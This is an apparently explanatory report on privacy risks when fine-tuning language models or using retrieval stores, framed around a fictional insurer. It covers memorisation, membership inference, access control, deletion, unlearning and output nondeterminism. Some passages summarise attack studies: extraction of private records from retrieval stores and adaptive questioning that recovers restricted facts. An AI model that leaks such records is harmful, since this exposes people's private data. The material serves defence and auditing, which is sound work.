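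| Training | Records nearly reproduced, 10 copies | Records nearly reproduced, 1 copy | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 50.9% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 6.2% | 1.7% | 51.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 37.9% | 2.6% | 51.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 51.1% | 3.1% | 51.0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 58.1% | 3.5% | 54.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1024 | 62.3% | 4.1% | 53.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 62.4% | 4.2% | 53.8% |

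By rank 1024, the adapter has lost its advantage. The standard adapter in this study had about 25 million parameters at rank 16, or 0.77% of the model. At rank 1024 it would have 64 times as many, or about half as many as the model. Freezing the base weights therefore gives no protection if the adapter is large enough. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that memorisation rises with LoRA rank and then levels off.

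The number of trained weights can't fully explain how much a model memorises. Between ranks 16 and 128, memorisation of repeated records rose eightfold while accuracy stayed the same. But four other LoRA runs in the study, also at the standard rank of 16, nearly reproduced 29% to 42% of the repeated records, compared with 6.2% in the table. Three of the four were also more accurate, at 55% to 56%. The runs differed in α and probably in learning rate, so an operator can't count on a low rank alone to limit memorisation.

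Wang and Li cite a 2022 study that supports this. In that study, training only a model's last part, the output head, leaked more data than training the whole model, even though far fewer weights changed. Wang and Li found the opposite with their own plagiarism test, but they also trained the last two layers and measured leakage differently.

Less learning probably explains some of the very low LoRA figures, including the 1.5% for GPT-2, but not all of them, since Bossy and colleagues found lower memorisation at similar exam accuracy. Exam accuracy, though, doesn't show how much a model learned from the patient records. LoRA may protect patients because it learns the general subject and less about each file. This suits an insurer that wants a polite tone, but not one that wants the model to know what is in each customer's file, since the protection comes from learning less of that information.

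Overfitting also affects how much a fine-tuned model reveals. Ilić and colleagues found that, over three passes through the data, their membership test improved as the gap widened between the model's loss on training text and on new text. Bossy and colleagues found that memorisation kept growing after accuracy had stopped improving. But LoRA memorised less than full fine-tuning throughout training, at similar accuracy, so stopping full fine-tuning early would not have removed the difference.

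In a more theoretical explanation, which Bossy and colleagues take from other researchers, LoRA behaves roughly like training with random noise that weakens as the rank rises. This fits the table, but the noise doesn't guarantee that any particular record stays hidden, because nobody chose it for that purpose.

### Results less favourable to LoRA

In *SOFT*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 texts from each of six collections and ran ten membership tests. At a 1% false-positive rate, the tests identified an average of 36.0% of the training texts after full fine-tuning and 18.1% after LoRA.

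That average includes weak tests, such as one that doesn't use the model at all and only checks whether members and non-members use different words. A real attacker would choose a strong test. The most successful tests found about 84% of members after full fine-tuning and still found about 30% after LoRA.

The paper is inconsistent about whether LoRA reduces utility. It reports that LoRA protects privacy better "but results in significant utility loss", and elsewhere that the researchers trained both kinds of model to the same level of performance. If the LoRA models did learn less, part of the difference in privacy also comes from weaker training.

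Quantised adapters are a bigger gap in the evidence, since there seems to be no direct test of whether QLoRA leaks more or less than LoRA. The closest study is *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026), which planted private data in the training sets of small models, trained them by full fine-tuning or LoRA, and studied leakage when the models were stored in 4 bits for release. Rounding a model after training can blur what it has learned. QLoRA rounds only the frozen base weights, so what the adapter learns stays intact. If leakage depends mostly on capacity, QLoRA and LoRA adapters of the same rank should leak about equally, but an operator would have to train both on the same data to find out.

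### Removing repeats and stopping early

Removing repeated text is the easiest defence, and the rank table shows how much it can help. With full fine-tuning, the model nearly reproduced 62.4% of the records that appeared ten times and 4.2% of those that appeared once. The work is mainly in finding the repeats. An exact-match search wouldn't be enough for the insurer, because Mrs Hall's address could appear in ten otherwise different letters.

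Removing names and addresses would help with that, but Bossy and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which none of three off-the-shelf tools removed everything it should have from the same collection of medical records. Removing repeated passages also does little against membership inference, which identified 99% of members in the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 even though no passages had been deliberately repeated in the training data.

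Stopping training early, once accuracy has levelled off, avoids further memorisation without reducing accuracy. But in the federated experiments, full fine-tuning reached its best accuracy in the last two of five rounds, when its memorisation was furthest above LoRA's, so stopping sooner would have made the model slightly less accurate.

It also starts too late to prevent membership inference. In a smaller test on GPT-2-XL, Ilić and colleagues identified 54.1% of the members of the training set after one pass through the data and 90.2% after three. Even the high figures in their main audit come from the saved copy of the model with the lowest loss on held-out text, the copy a careful operator would choose.

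Other changes to training look promising for reducing reproduction. One, called Goldfish loss, leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a complete passage. With about one token in three left out, the share of repeated records that a LoRA model nearly reproduced fell from 29.2% to 4.3%, and accuracy stayed at about 55%. Another is gradient clipping, which shrinks any training step above a set size. A very low limit cut the share from 42.4% to 9.3% without hurting accuracy. Bossy and colleagues measured only reproduction in these runs, so a membership test might still succeed.

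SOFT is a defence that replaces the most exposed training texts with partial paraphrases. It lowered the average true-positive rate from 36.0% to 2.9%, close to the base model's. When the attacker knew the method, the rate on one collection rose from 3.3% to as much as 14.9%. The bigger problem for an insurer is that a paraphrased file can still contain Mrs Hall's address. The study used outside commercial models to write the paraphrases, and an insurer that did the same would send its customers' files to another company.

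### Differentially private training

Every defence so far rests on tests that somebody has already tried. Differential privacy instead limits what any test can learn about one record, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

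P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

Let S be the set of models that would lead a tester to conclude that Mrs Hall's file was in the training data. The left side is then the true-positive rate for her file, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. If ε is 1, e^ε is 2.72, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate can have a true-positive rate of at most 2.7%, plus δ. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000 and the limit is far above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the true-positive rate at all. At a 1% false-positive rate, this happens once ε exceeds about 4.6.

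Differentially private training usually calculates a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total. Shortening limits how much one example can change the weights, and the noise hides the change that remains. The same procedure works on a LoRA adapter.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 1B with scientific papers. The table gives results for one of their stronger membership tests, which combines several others. Lower perplexity is better.

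| ε | Highest true-positive rate the guarantee allows at 1% false positives, ignoring δ | Measured true-positive rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | not applicable | 4.1% | 13.19 |
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 2.0% | 13.21 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 12.86 |
| 10 | no useful limit | 2.5% | 12.65 |
| 100 | no useful limit | 4.7% | 11.66 |

Some measured rates are higher than the guarantee allows, but the base model scored 4.1% before the researchers trained it, so the test was probably picking up chance differences between the two groups of papers. If each group had 1,000 papers, as in the main experiments, a 1% false-positive rate would correspond to only ten papers.

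The last column shows that the model learned less under stronger privacy settings. At ε = 0.01, it learned nothing useful. At ε = 1, perplexity fell by 2.5%, compared with 11.6% at ε = 100. The researchers also reported that training at ε = 1 took 67% more computing. At ε = 100, the formal guarantee is worthless, yet the measured rate was barely above the base model's. A broader measure did show more leakage, as the chance that a random member scored higher than a random non-member rose from 54% in the base model to 74%. Noisy training may therefore protect people in practice when its guarantee doesn't, but the operator is then relying on known tests again.

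A small ε can give a person weak protection if the guarantee applies to single files. If Mrs Hall has ten files, ε = 1 for each file becomes ε = 10 for her as a person. To avoid this, the insurer would have to treat all her files as one record, but that still wouldn't cover a neighbour's claim that mentions the burglary at number 12. Bossy and colleagues also point out that nobody can say exactly where a secret begins and ends in ordinary language, and they cite researchers who extracted personal information from models trained with this kind of guarantee.

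The guarantee also doesn't hide general patterns. If the model learns that burglars in Mill Lane usually come in through back windows, it may reveal how Mrs Hall's burglar probably got in, whether or not her file was in the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover the base model's original training or the documents that the assistant retrieves either.

### Auditing the insurer's model

The insurer could write 2,000 fictitious claim files, choose 1,000 at random for training and keep the rest out. Without random selection, a test can succeed by detecting other differences between the two groups. On computer code, for example, the tests used by Zhang and colleagues identified an average of 7.8% of "members" (training examples) before the base model had been fine-tuned on them, probably because of such differences. The insurer should also run every test on its base model and count only the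 increase after training as leakage.

The insurer should give its testers the token probabilities and the base model, even if customers will never have them, because a weak test can be falsely reassuring. On the fully fine-tuned GPT-2, an earlier leading test identified 31.4% of the members of the training set, while the test by Ilić and colleagues identified 82.6%. With 1,000 files held out, the insurer can only roughly estimate a 1% false-positive rate, and it would need around 10,000 to make a useful estimate of a 0.1% rate. It should repeat some of the fictitious files ten times, since real customers' details recur.

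If the insurer is training the model to sound polite, it can avoid most of this risk by writing its examples about invented customers. The assistant can look up Mrs Hall's real details in a data store when it needs them, although a data store can also leak.

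## Keeping private records in a store: access and deletion

The usual privacy argument for retrieval is that operators of a store, unlike operators of a trained model, can check who is asking before releasing a record and can delete a record on request. Mrs Hall needs both, because other customers should never see her file and the assistant shouldn't be able to use it at all after her erasure request.

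The argument is largely right that a store makes it possible to control access to records and delete them. But an insurer that loads every file into one index and lets everyone search it has no access control, and an ordinary delete command can leave much of a record on the disk.

### Checking permission before the search

Suppose each passage in the store carries a list of the people who may read it. The software learns who is asking from the login, not from anything the user types. It sets aside every passage that this person may not read, and only then looks for the best matches. For a user u and a question q, the search returns

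the k passages d with the highest score(q, d), among those that list u as a reader

If Mrs Hall's neighbour asks about burglaries in Mill Lane, her file might match his question better than anything else in the store. But the search excludes it, so the model can't repeat it, however he words the question.

Without an access check, a search ranks passages only by relevance, so the top result can be someone else's record. *Securing the Agent* (2026), a study of stores shared by several organisations, reports that searches without this check leaked another organisation's data in 98% to 100% of probes.

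Some systems search first and check permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, cites one study in which this order still exposed forbidden passages for 86.1% of queries. Checking late can also make answers worse. If four of the five best matches belong to other customers, the model gets only one passage, whereas a search restricted from the start would have found five.

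In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, enforcing permissions inside the database cut leaks between accounts from two to none over 1,000 queries, a difference that could easily be chance. The better reason to trust this design is that the model never receives passages the user isn't allowed to see.

The check also depends on correct labels. When a program splits Mrs Hall's file into passages, each passage must keep the file's list of readers. If a letter about her burglary is in her neighbour's claim file, he will pass the check for that letter. Liu and colleagues describe defences that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. Having a model infer permissions from the text isn't obviously better. In one test of 389 queries, such a filter scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while simple fixed rules scored 0.93 to 0.94.

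An operator could instead give the model everything and tell it what each user may know. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B had a leakage rate of 46.5% under such instructions. The rate fell to 33.8% when Qwen checked its own answers in a second pass, and to 10.4% when GPT-5.1 checked them. Training Qwen for the task lowered the rate to 6.3%. These methods may help when a user is entitled to part of a document, but a leakage rate of 6% is far too high when the records are other people's claim files.

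A system can also pass a privacy test without enforcing any access permissions. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether personal memory assistants withheld their owner's secrets from other people. When they did, it was because they lacked the fact, not because they applied a permission. In one system based on keyword search, the conversation containing the secret fell outside the top ten results for 76.7% of the 73 questions, so improving the search could make the assistant leak more secrets.

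The system must also check the permissions of everyone who will read the answer. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose that a system use only content that all participants in an interaction are allowed to see. A claims handler may have permission to read Mrs Hall's file, but if the handler asks the assistant to draft a letter to her neighbour, the search should leave that file out.

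Research on this is still thin. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems. They scored access control for vector databases 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity, on scales from 0 to 1. They also found much less work on employees who see records they shouldn't than on leaks to end users, though employees may be the bigger risk for an insurer with a large call centre.

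### Why a trained model can't make the same check

Suppose training on Mrs Hall's file raises one weight by 0.003, and training on her neighbour's file lowers the same weight by 0.001. The finished model contains only the net change of 0.002 and uses it for every user. Nothing in the model marks which part came from Mrs Hall, so no program can leave it out when her neighbour asks a question. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cleanly separating restricted knowledge from general abilities in shared weights is nearly impossible without damaging the model.

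An operator can train the model to refuse certain users, but the information stays in the weights and the refusal can fail. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose letting people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training set. This rule may be stricter than necessary for a small adapter that reproduces almost none of its training data, but it doesn't depend on a leakage test.

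Suppose the insurer has 40 staff on home claims, 25 on travel claims and 5 managers. Home staff and managers may read 6,000 home files, travel staff and managers may read 4,000 travel files, and everyone may read 500 general guides.

| Who may use the model | Documents available for training | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 70 staff | 500 | 35,000 |
| Home staff and managers (45) | 6,500 | 292,500 |
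| Travel staff and managers (30) | 4,500 | 135,000 |
| Managers (5) | 10,500 | 52,500 |

A model that all staff can use can learn from very few documents, and only five people could use one that learned from all of them. Bhatt and colleagues consider a separate model for each user too expensive. They suggest, among other options, choosing the combination with the highest number of users multiplied by number of documents, which here is home staff and managers. Finding the best combination is computationally hard in a large company, so their method starts from the groups that already appear in the documents' access lists. Microsoft uses an early version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a service that fine-tunes models on a company's documents.

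Under this rule, the insurer couldn't train a shared model for its customer assistant on any claim file, because no claim file is open to every customer.

### What a permitted passage can reveal

Permission filtering controls which passages reach the model, but not what the model does with them. A model can repeat anything in its input, so an operator should assume that users could see the full text of any passage the search can return for them.

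Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tried to extract private records from two stores, using models that are now old. One store held doctor-patient conversations and the other held emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company. Each test used 250 prompts. When the researchers sought no particular record, GPT-3.5 Turbo copied at least 20 tokens from the store in response to 115 prompts for the medical store and 116 for the emails. When they sought conversations about particular diseases, it did so for 183 prompts, compared with 54 for Llama 2 13B.

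Putting the most relevant passages first made almost no difference to leakage. Summarising the passages before passing them to the model roughly halved leakage when the researchers sought nothing in particular. It helped little when they sought specific information, and it increased the number of personal details leaked from the emails. A summary written to answer a question tends to keep the information requested.

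Better models may still leak private text. *LeakDojo* (2026) reports that models may leak more when they follow instructions more closely, and that changes that make answers more faithful to the documents can also increase leakage. The insurer wants a model that reliably repeats the new 400-pound excess from the policy page, but that model may repeat private text just as reliably.

Blocking copied text isn't enough either, because a model can reveal a fact without quoting the record. If someone asks whether Mrs Hall has claimed for a burglary, the answer "yes" gives it away. Liu and colleagues gave four models documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and barred them from quoting some of these. Without protection, the models copied runs of 20 tokens from the restricted documents in 64.1% to 89.1% of cases. A filter that removed matching text reduced this to zero. Yet a tester who could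 ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3 8B and 31.7% from Qwen2.5 3B. The margin of error for the first figure runs from 36.7% to 60.8%, but even the low end is a serious leak.

Xu and colleagues call text "protected knowledge" when it may support an answer but a policy limits how much of it users may see. The insurer's staff guide to staged burglaries is an example, and these results are another reason to keep it out of the customers' search.

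Published claims that a defence works warrant some caution. Of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 reported an improvement, but only 11 let the attacker adapt over several questions. Only 16 considered a user who was allowed to search the store, as every customer and employee is here. The most common test collections were public trivia and web-search questions, which contain few secrets.

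### Retrieval and the base model's own training data

Zeng and colleagues also found a possible privacy benefit. They tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model whose original training data included the Enron emails, to see how much of that data it revealed when different text was added to its input. They used 5,000 prompts to look for personal details. They also gave the model the openings of 1,000 training examples and counted how many it continued much as in the original.

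| Text added to the input | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Phone numbers from the store | Training examples continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | none | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | none | 211 |
| Medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
| Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 0 | 70 |
| A different email collection | 4 | 17 | 65 | 33 |

Random characters alone removed most of the email addresses, so part of that effect came simply from putting other text before the prompt. But random characters barely affected the number of continued examples, while retrieved passages cut it by two thirds or more, probably because the model relied on the passages instead of what it had memorised.

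In the last row, where the store held another email collection, the total number of phone numbers revealed rose from 27 to 82 because the model repeated numbers from the retrieved emails. Retrieval can keep a model from revealing its training data, but it improves privacy overall only if the store's contents are harmless to reveal. GPT-Neo is much smaller and older than the models in current products, so the effect in those models could be quite different.

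### Deleting a record from a store

By the time Mrs Hall asks the insurer to erase her record, one file may have become dozens of items, including the original document, the passages cut from it, their embeddings and keyword index entries. Her details may also be in cached answers, staff members' conversation histories, logs of the model's inputs and nightly backups. Bodea and colleagues warn that a system can bring back stored questions and answers in later conversations, including other users' conversations. If the insurer saved the passages retrieved for its test answers, it must delete those copies too. It can delete all of these items only if it recorded where each one came from.

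Even the database may keep data it appears to delete. Many vector databases hide a deleted embedding but leave it on the disk, to keep searches fast. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia articles into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them with its ordinary delete command. Searches no longer returned the deleted articles, but the files on disk didn't shrink, and the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings almost exactly. The index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, had no working delete command. In a third product, Weaviate, the files grew after deletion, which suggests that the data remained, but the researchers couldn't read the embeddings to confirm it.

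An embedding can reveal some of the text it was made from. Using an existing model that turns embeddings back into approximate text, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places in 98 deleted biographies of living people. They recovered almost nothing useful from real intensive-care notes, probably because the model had not learned that kind of writing, and a model better suited to clinical notes might recover more.

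A customer chatting with the assistant couldn't do any of this, because it requires the database's raw files. The danger comes from a dishonest administrator or a stolen backup. The insurer can remove the record from the live copy by rebuilding the index without it. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests. Destroying the key also makes encrypted backups unreadable, unless someone has backed up the key. The researchers found that ordinary deletion could leave the key on the disk.

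### Deleting a record from trained weights

If the insurer trained on Mrs Hall's file, deleting the file doesn't change the model. The dependable remedy is to discard the trained weights and train again without the file. With LoRA, the insurer deletes the adapter and trains a new one on the remaining files, while full fine-tuning requires repeating the whole run from the base model.

Either way, it must start from weights that were not trained on her file, because further training on other people's records wouldn't reliably remove hers. It must also delete saved copies of the old weights and any training examples derived from her file. Some of those examples may be paraphrases of her claim, added to help the model learn it. They may not contain her name, so a search for it could miss them.

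Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining. A common method reverses the usual training on the unwanted text and continues ordinary training on other text, so that the model keeps its abilities. The program minimises

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where λ sets how hard it pushes. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 0.5 as Mrs Hall's house number, and unlearning lowers it to 0.01. The model will now rarely produce the number, but it may still pick it from a list, or the number may return after another change to the weights.

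Storing the model in 4 bits can be such a change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reports that models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities still had an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel small changes. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0300 to 0.0295 in a block whose largest weight is 0.08, the 4-bit format described earlier stores both values as 0.027.

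Refusals are a poor measure of deletion for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues point out that some studies of unlearning in retrieval systems count how often the system declines to answer. This count measures whether the system follows a policy, not whether the information has been deleted.

| Where Mrs Hall's record is | What the insurer does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Deletes the file and everything derived from it, then rebuilds the index | Backups, logs, cached answers, mentions in other files |
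| Adapter | Deletes it and trains a new one without her file | Old adapter copies, merged models, paraphrased examples |
| Fully fine-tuned model | Retrains from the base model without her file | Old model copies, paraphrased examples |
| Either kind of trained model, with approximate unlearning | Adjusts the existing weights | Information that tests miss or that later changes restore |

The insurer can test unlearning with the fictitious claim files from its leakage audit. It would train a model on them, apply unlearning to half, and compare the result with a model trained without that half. If a membership test can still distinguish the two models, the unlearning is incomplete. The insurer should repeat the comparison after compressing the model and after its next round of training.

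### One adapter for each customer or group

As a compromise, the insurer could train a separate adapter on each customer's records, attach it only after that customer logs in, and delete it on request. At rank 16, each adapter for an 8-billion-weight model would take about 88 MB, so adapters for 100,000 customers would need about 8.8 TB of storage, which is affordable.

Training a separate adapter for each customer is hard to justify because each customer has only a few documents, models learn facts poorly from a few examples, and every new letter would require more training. Putting Mrs Hall's file in the model's input is cheaper and more accurate. Separate adapters make more sense for groups with plenty of shared material. AdapterSwap, a system described in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), gives each access level its own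 adapters and selects and combines them for each request. *Permit* (2026) notes that the work of maintaining separate modules grows with the number of roles, permission levels and subjects.

Grouping records to make deletion easy doesn't necessarily restrict who can see them. If the insurer divides 100,000 customers at random into 100 groups, deleting Mrs Hall's record means retraining one adapter on 999 customers' files instead of 99,999. But any customer who uses that adapter might extract details about the others in the group. To control access as well, the insurer must limit each adapter to people who are allowed to read every record it was trained on, as under Bhatt's rule. Merging the adapters into one model would remove both the access control and the easy deletion.

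### When the supplier trains on retrieved passages

An insurer that rents a model sends its supplier every passage the search retrieves. If the supplier trains on those passages, Mrs Hall's record can end up in weights the insurer doesn't control. Large suppliers say they don't train on business customers' documents by default, but customers have had no good way to check.

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, tested a possible audit for models trained by reinforcement learning. This kind of training mostly changes how a model behaves and leaves few memorised passages to look for. The auditor therefore plants a habit. Some documents contain a rare marker, and the auditor gives good ratings to answers about those documents when they include a distinctive pattern, such as an odd signature. If the supplier trains on these conversations with the documents included, the model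 should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern whenever it sees the marker. The auditor then calculates, over many new documents, the average of

log P(pattern | document with marker) − log P(pattern | same document without marker)

For each of two tasks, the researchers trained 100 small models, half of them with the documents and half without. On the question-answering task, the average effect was about 0.08, meaning the marker made the pattern about 8% more probable. With the threshold set to allow 10% false alarms, the audit detected 67% of the models trained on the documents, though the interval runs from 33% to 77%. On meeting summaries, it detected 60%. A conventional test for memorised random text did little better than chance.

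A positive result would be weak evidence against a particular supplier. If half of all suppliers broke their promise, 87% of positive results would be correct, but that would fall to 26% if only one in twenty did.

The planted conversations also made up 1% of the training data, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. For a training set of 31,000 conversations, 1% is 310, which a determined auditor could supply. But one insurer's conversations may be a tiny fraction of what a large supplier collects, and the supplier may filter them out. The audit also needs token probabilities, which not every supplier provides. Chen and colleagues present the audit as a feasibility study.

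Even a supplier that passes might train on private data. In the experiment, the models that counted as compliant were still trained on the questions, answers and ratings, though not on the documents. If an answer quoted Mrs Hall's address, the model would be trained on it. The insurer's contract should therefore exclude questions and answers, as well as documents, from training.

### What European data-protection law says about model weights

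Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as records that the organisation must keep by law. The regulation clearly covers Mrs Hall's file in a store, but it covers a model trained on her file only if the model itself contains personal data.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, both the chance of extracting people's data from it and the chance of obtaining that data through questions, on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, regulators can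 order corrections, which may include deleting the model.

The opinion makes leakage tests legally relevant, though it sets no numerical limit. An insurer would struggle to argue that the risk is insignificant for a model like the fully fine-tuned Llama 2, where a membership test identified 99% of the training texts. It would have a better case for a low-rank adapter that had passed strong tests, though a later attack could weaken it.

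Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that leaving hidden embeddings on the disk may also breach the right to erasure, but this is their own reading of the law. The Board's opinion doesn't bind the British regulator, although UK law gives Mrs Hall a very similar right. Wherever it operates, the insurer should keep records of its leakage tests and every copy it deletes, because it may have to show a regulator what it did.

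## Predicting behaviour before release and keeping it stable in service

Before release, the insurer's testers ask the assistant about the home excess and get "400 pounds" every time, but customers may still get a different answer later. The same system can give different answers to the same question, and a second training run on the same data can produce a model that behaves differently. The documents, the customers' questions or the supplier's model can also change after testing.

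A fine-tuned model's weights stay fixed after release, which rules out one source of change, while staff can edit a retrieval store at any time. Supporters of fine-tuning often call it the more predictable method for this reason. However, a fine-tuned model's answers can still vary by chance, and fine-tuning adds variation that retrieval alone lacks, because each training run produces a slightly different model.

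### Chance in the choice of words

For each new token, the model calculates a score for every candidate. A setting called temperature controls how the program turns the scores into probabilities. With a score zᵢ for candidate i and a temperature T, the probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the token "400" has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1 and "250" has 10%, halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, giving 98.8% and 1.2%. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable token.

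A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. If an outdated page has raised the probability of "250", the old excess, to 51%, the assistant gives that answer every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it would be wrong about half the time, and a tester who repeated the question would notice that the answers varied.

Operators can also fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, this controls only the random draw. Small differences in the arithmetic can still change the probabilities.

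### Different answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes sending the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to an open Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

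This happens because a computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch size. Batch size changes with demand, so the arithmetic for the same question can differ slightly between busy and quiet periods. Nothing from other customers' messages enters the answer. When the researchers used calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this method increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

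In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on test scores by running four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve combinations, in percentage points. BF16 is the usual 16-bit format, and FP32 uses 32 bits. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

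| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is equivalent to fewer than three problems. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an early difference can grow over more text. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" was more likely by 0.01 percentage points. The two answers differed from that word on.

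Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to processor threads finishing their parts of a calculation in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for ordinary question answering, because running the same batch on the same machine gives the same result every time. It attributes the variation to changes in batch size instead. The results in the table also fit this explanation, since the twelve setups differed in batch size or hardware.

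*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation barely mattered for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and mattered most for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The figure in an answer about the excess should therefore be fairly stable when the policy page makes "400" almost certain, while the wording of a letter will vary more. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control the batch, so the insurer should ask each test question several times at the temperature it will use in service, even if that temperature is 0.

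### Two training runs on the same data

Training is also partly random. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes how the random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. In LoRA, for example, the matrix A usually starts with random numbers. Even a fixed seed may not reproduce a run exactly. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common way of calculating gradients for attention adds numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish.

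Two fine-tuning runs can reach the same score and still disagree about individual cases. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older text-classification model, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. On the true-or-false questions of BoolQ, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs gave the same answer to only 94.8% of the questions. If the insurer's sorting model behaved like this, replacing it with an equally accurate one from a second run would send about 520 of every 10,000 messages to a different department.

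Some tasks were much less stable. On one version of RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already reported large differences between seeds, especially on small datasets, and found that the best of many runs scored well above the expected score of a single run. An operator who trains ten models and keeps the best one should therefore test it again on new questions, because part of its lead was probably luck. Both studies used models that predate chat assistants, so the effects may differ in size for chat assistants.

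Fine-tuning also changes safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equal number of Alpaca examples. They loaded the models in 4-bit form, trained LoRA adapters with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each copy 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

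The widest spread came from Llama after four passes over Dolly, when it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed. This is a difference of about 40 answers between models trained with the same data and settings. Part of this difference probably came from testing, because the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. When they tested a single model five times at that temperature, its score also varied, and the scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of base models.

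Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the Llama models' average harmfulness but had no visible effect on the Mistral models. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a team that trained only one Llama model could have found the opposite. The effect of further training is also unsettled. Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness rise or stay level with more passes, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the same institute, later saw it fall again in most of their models.

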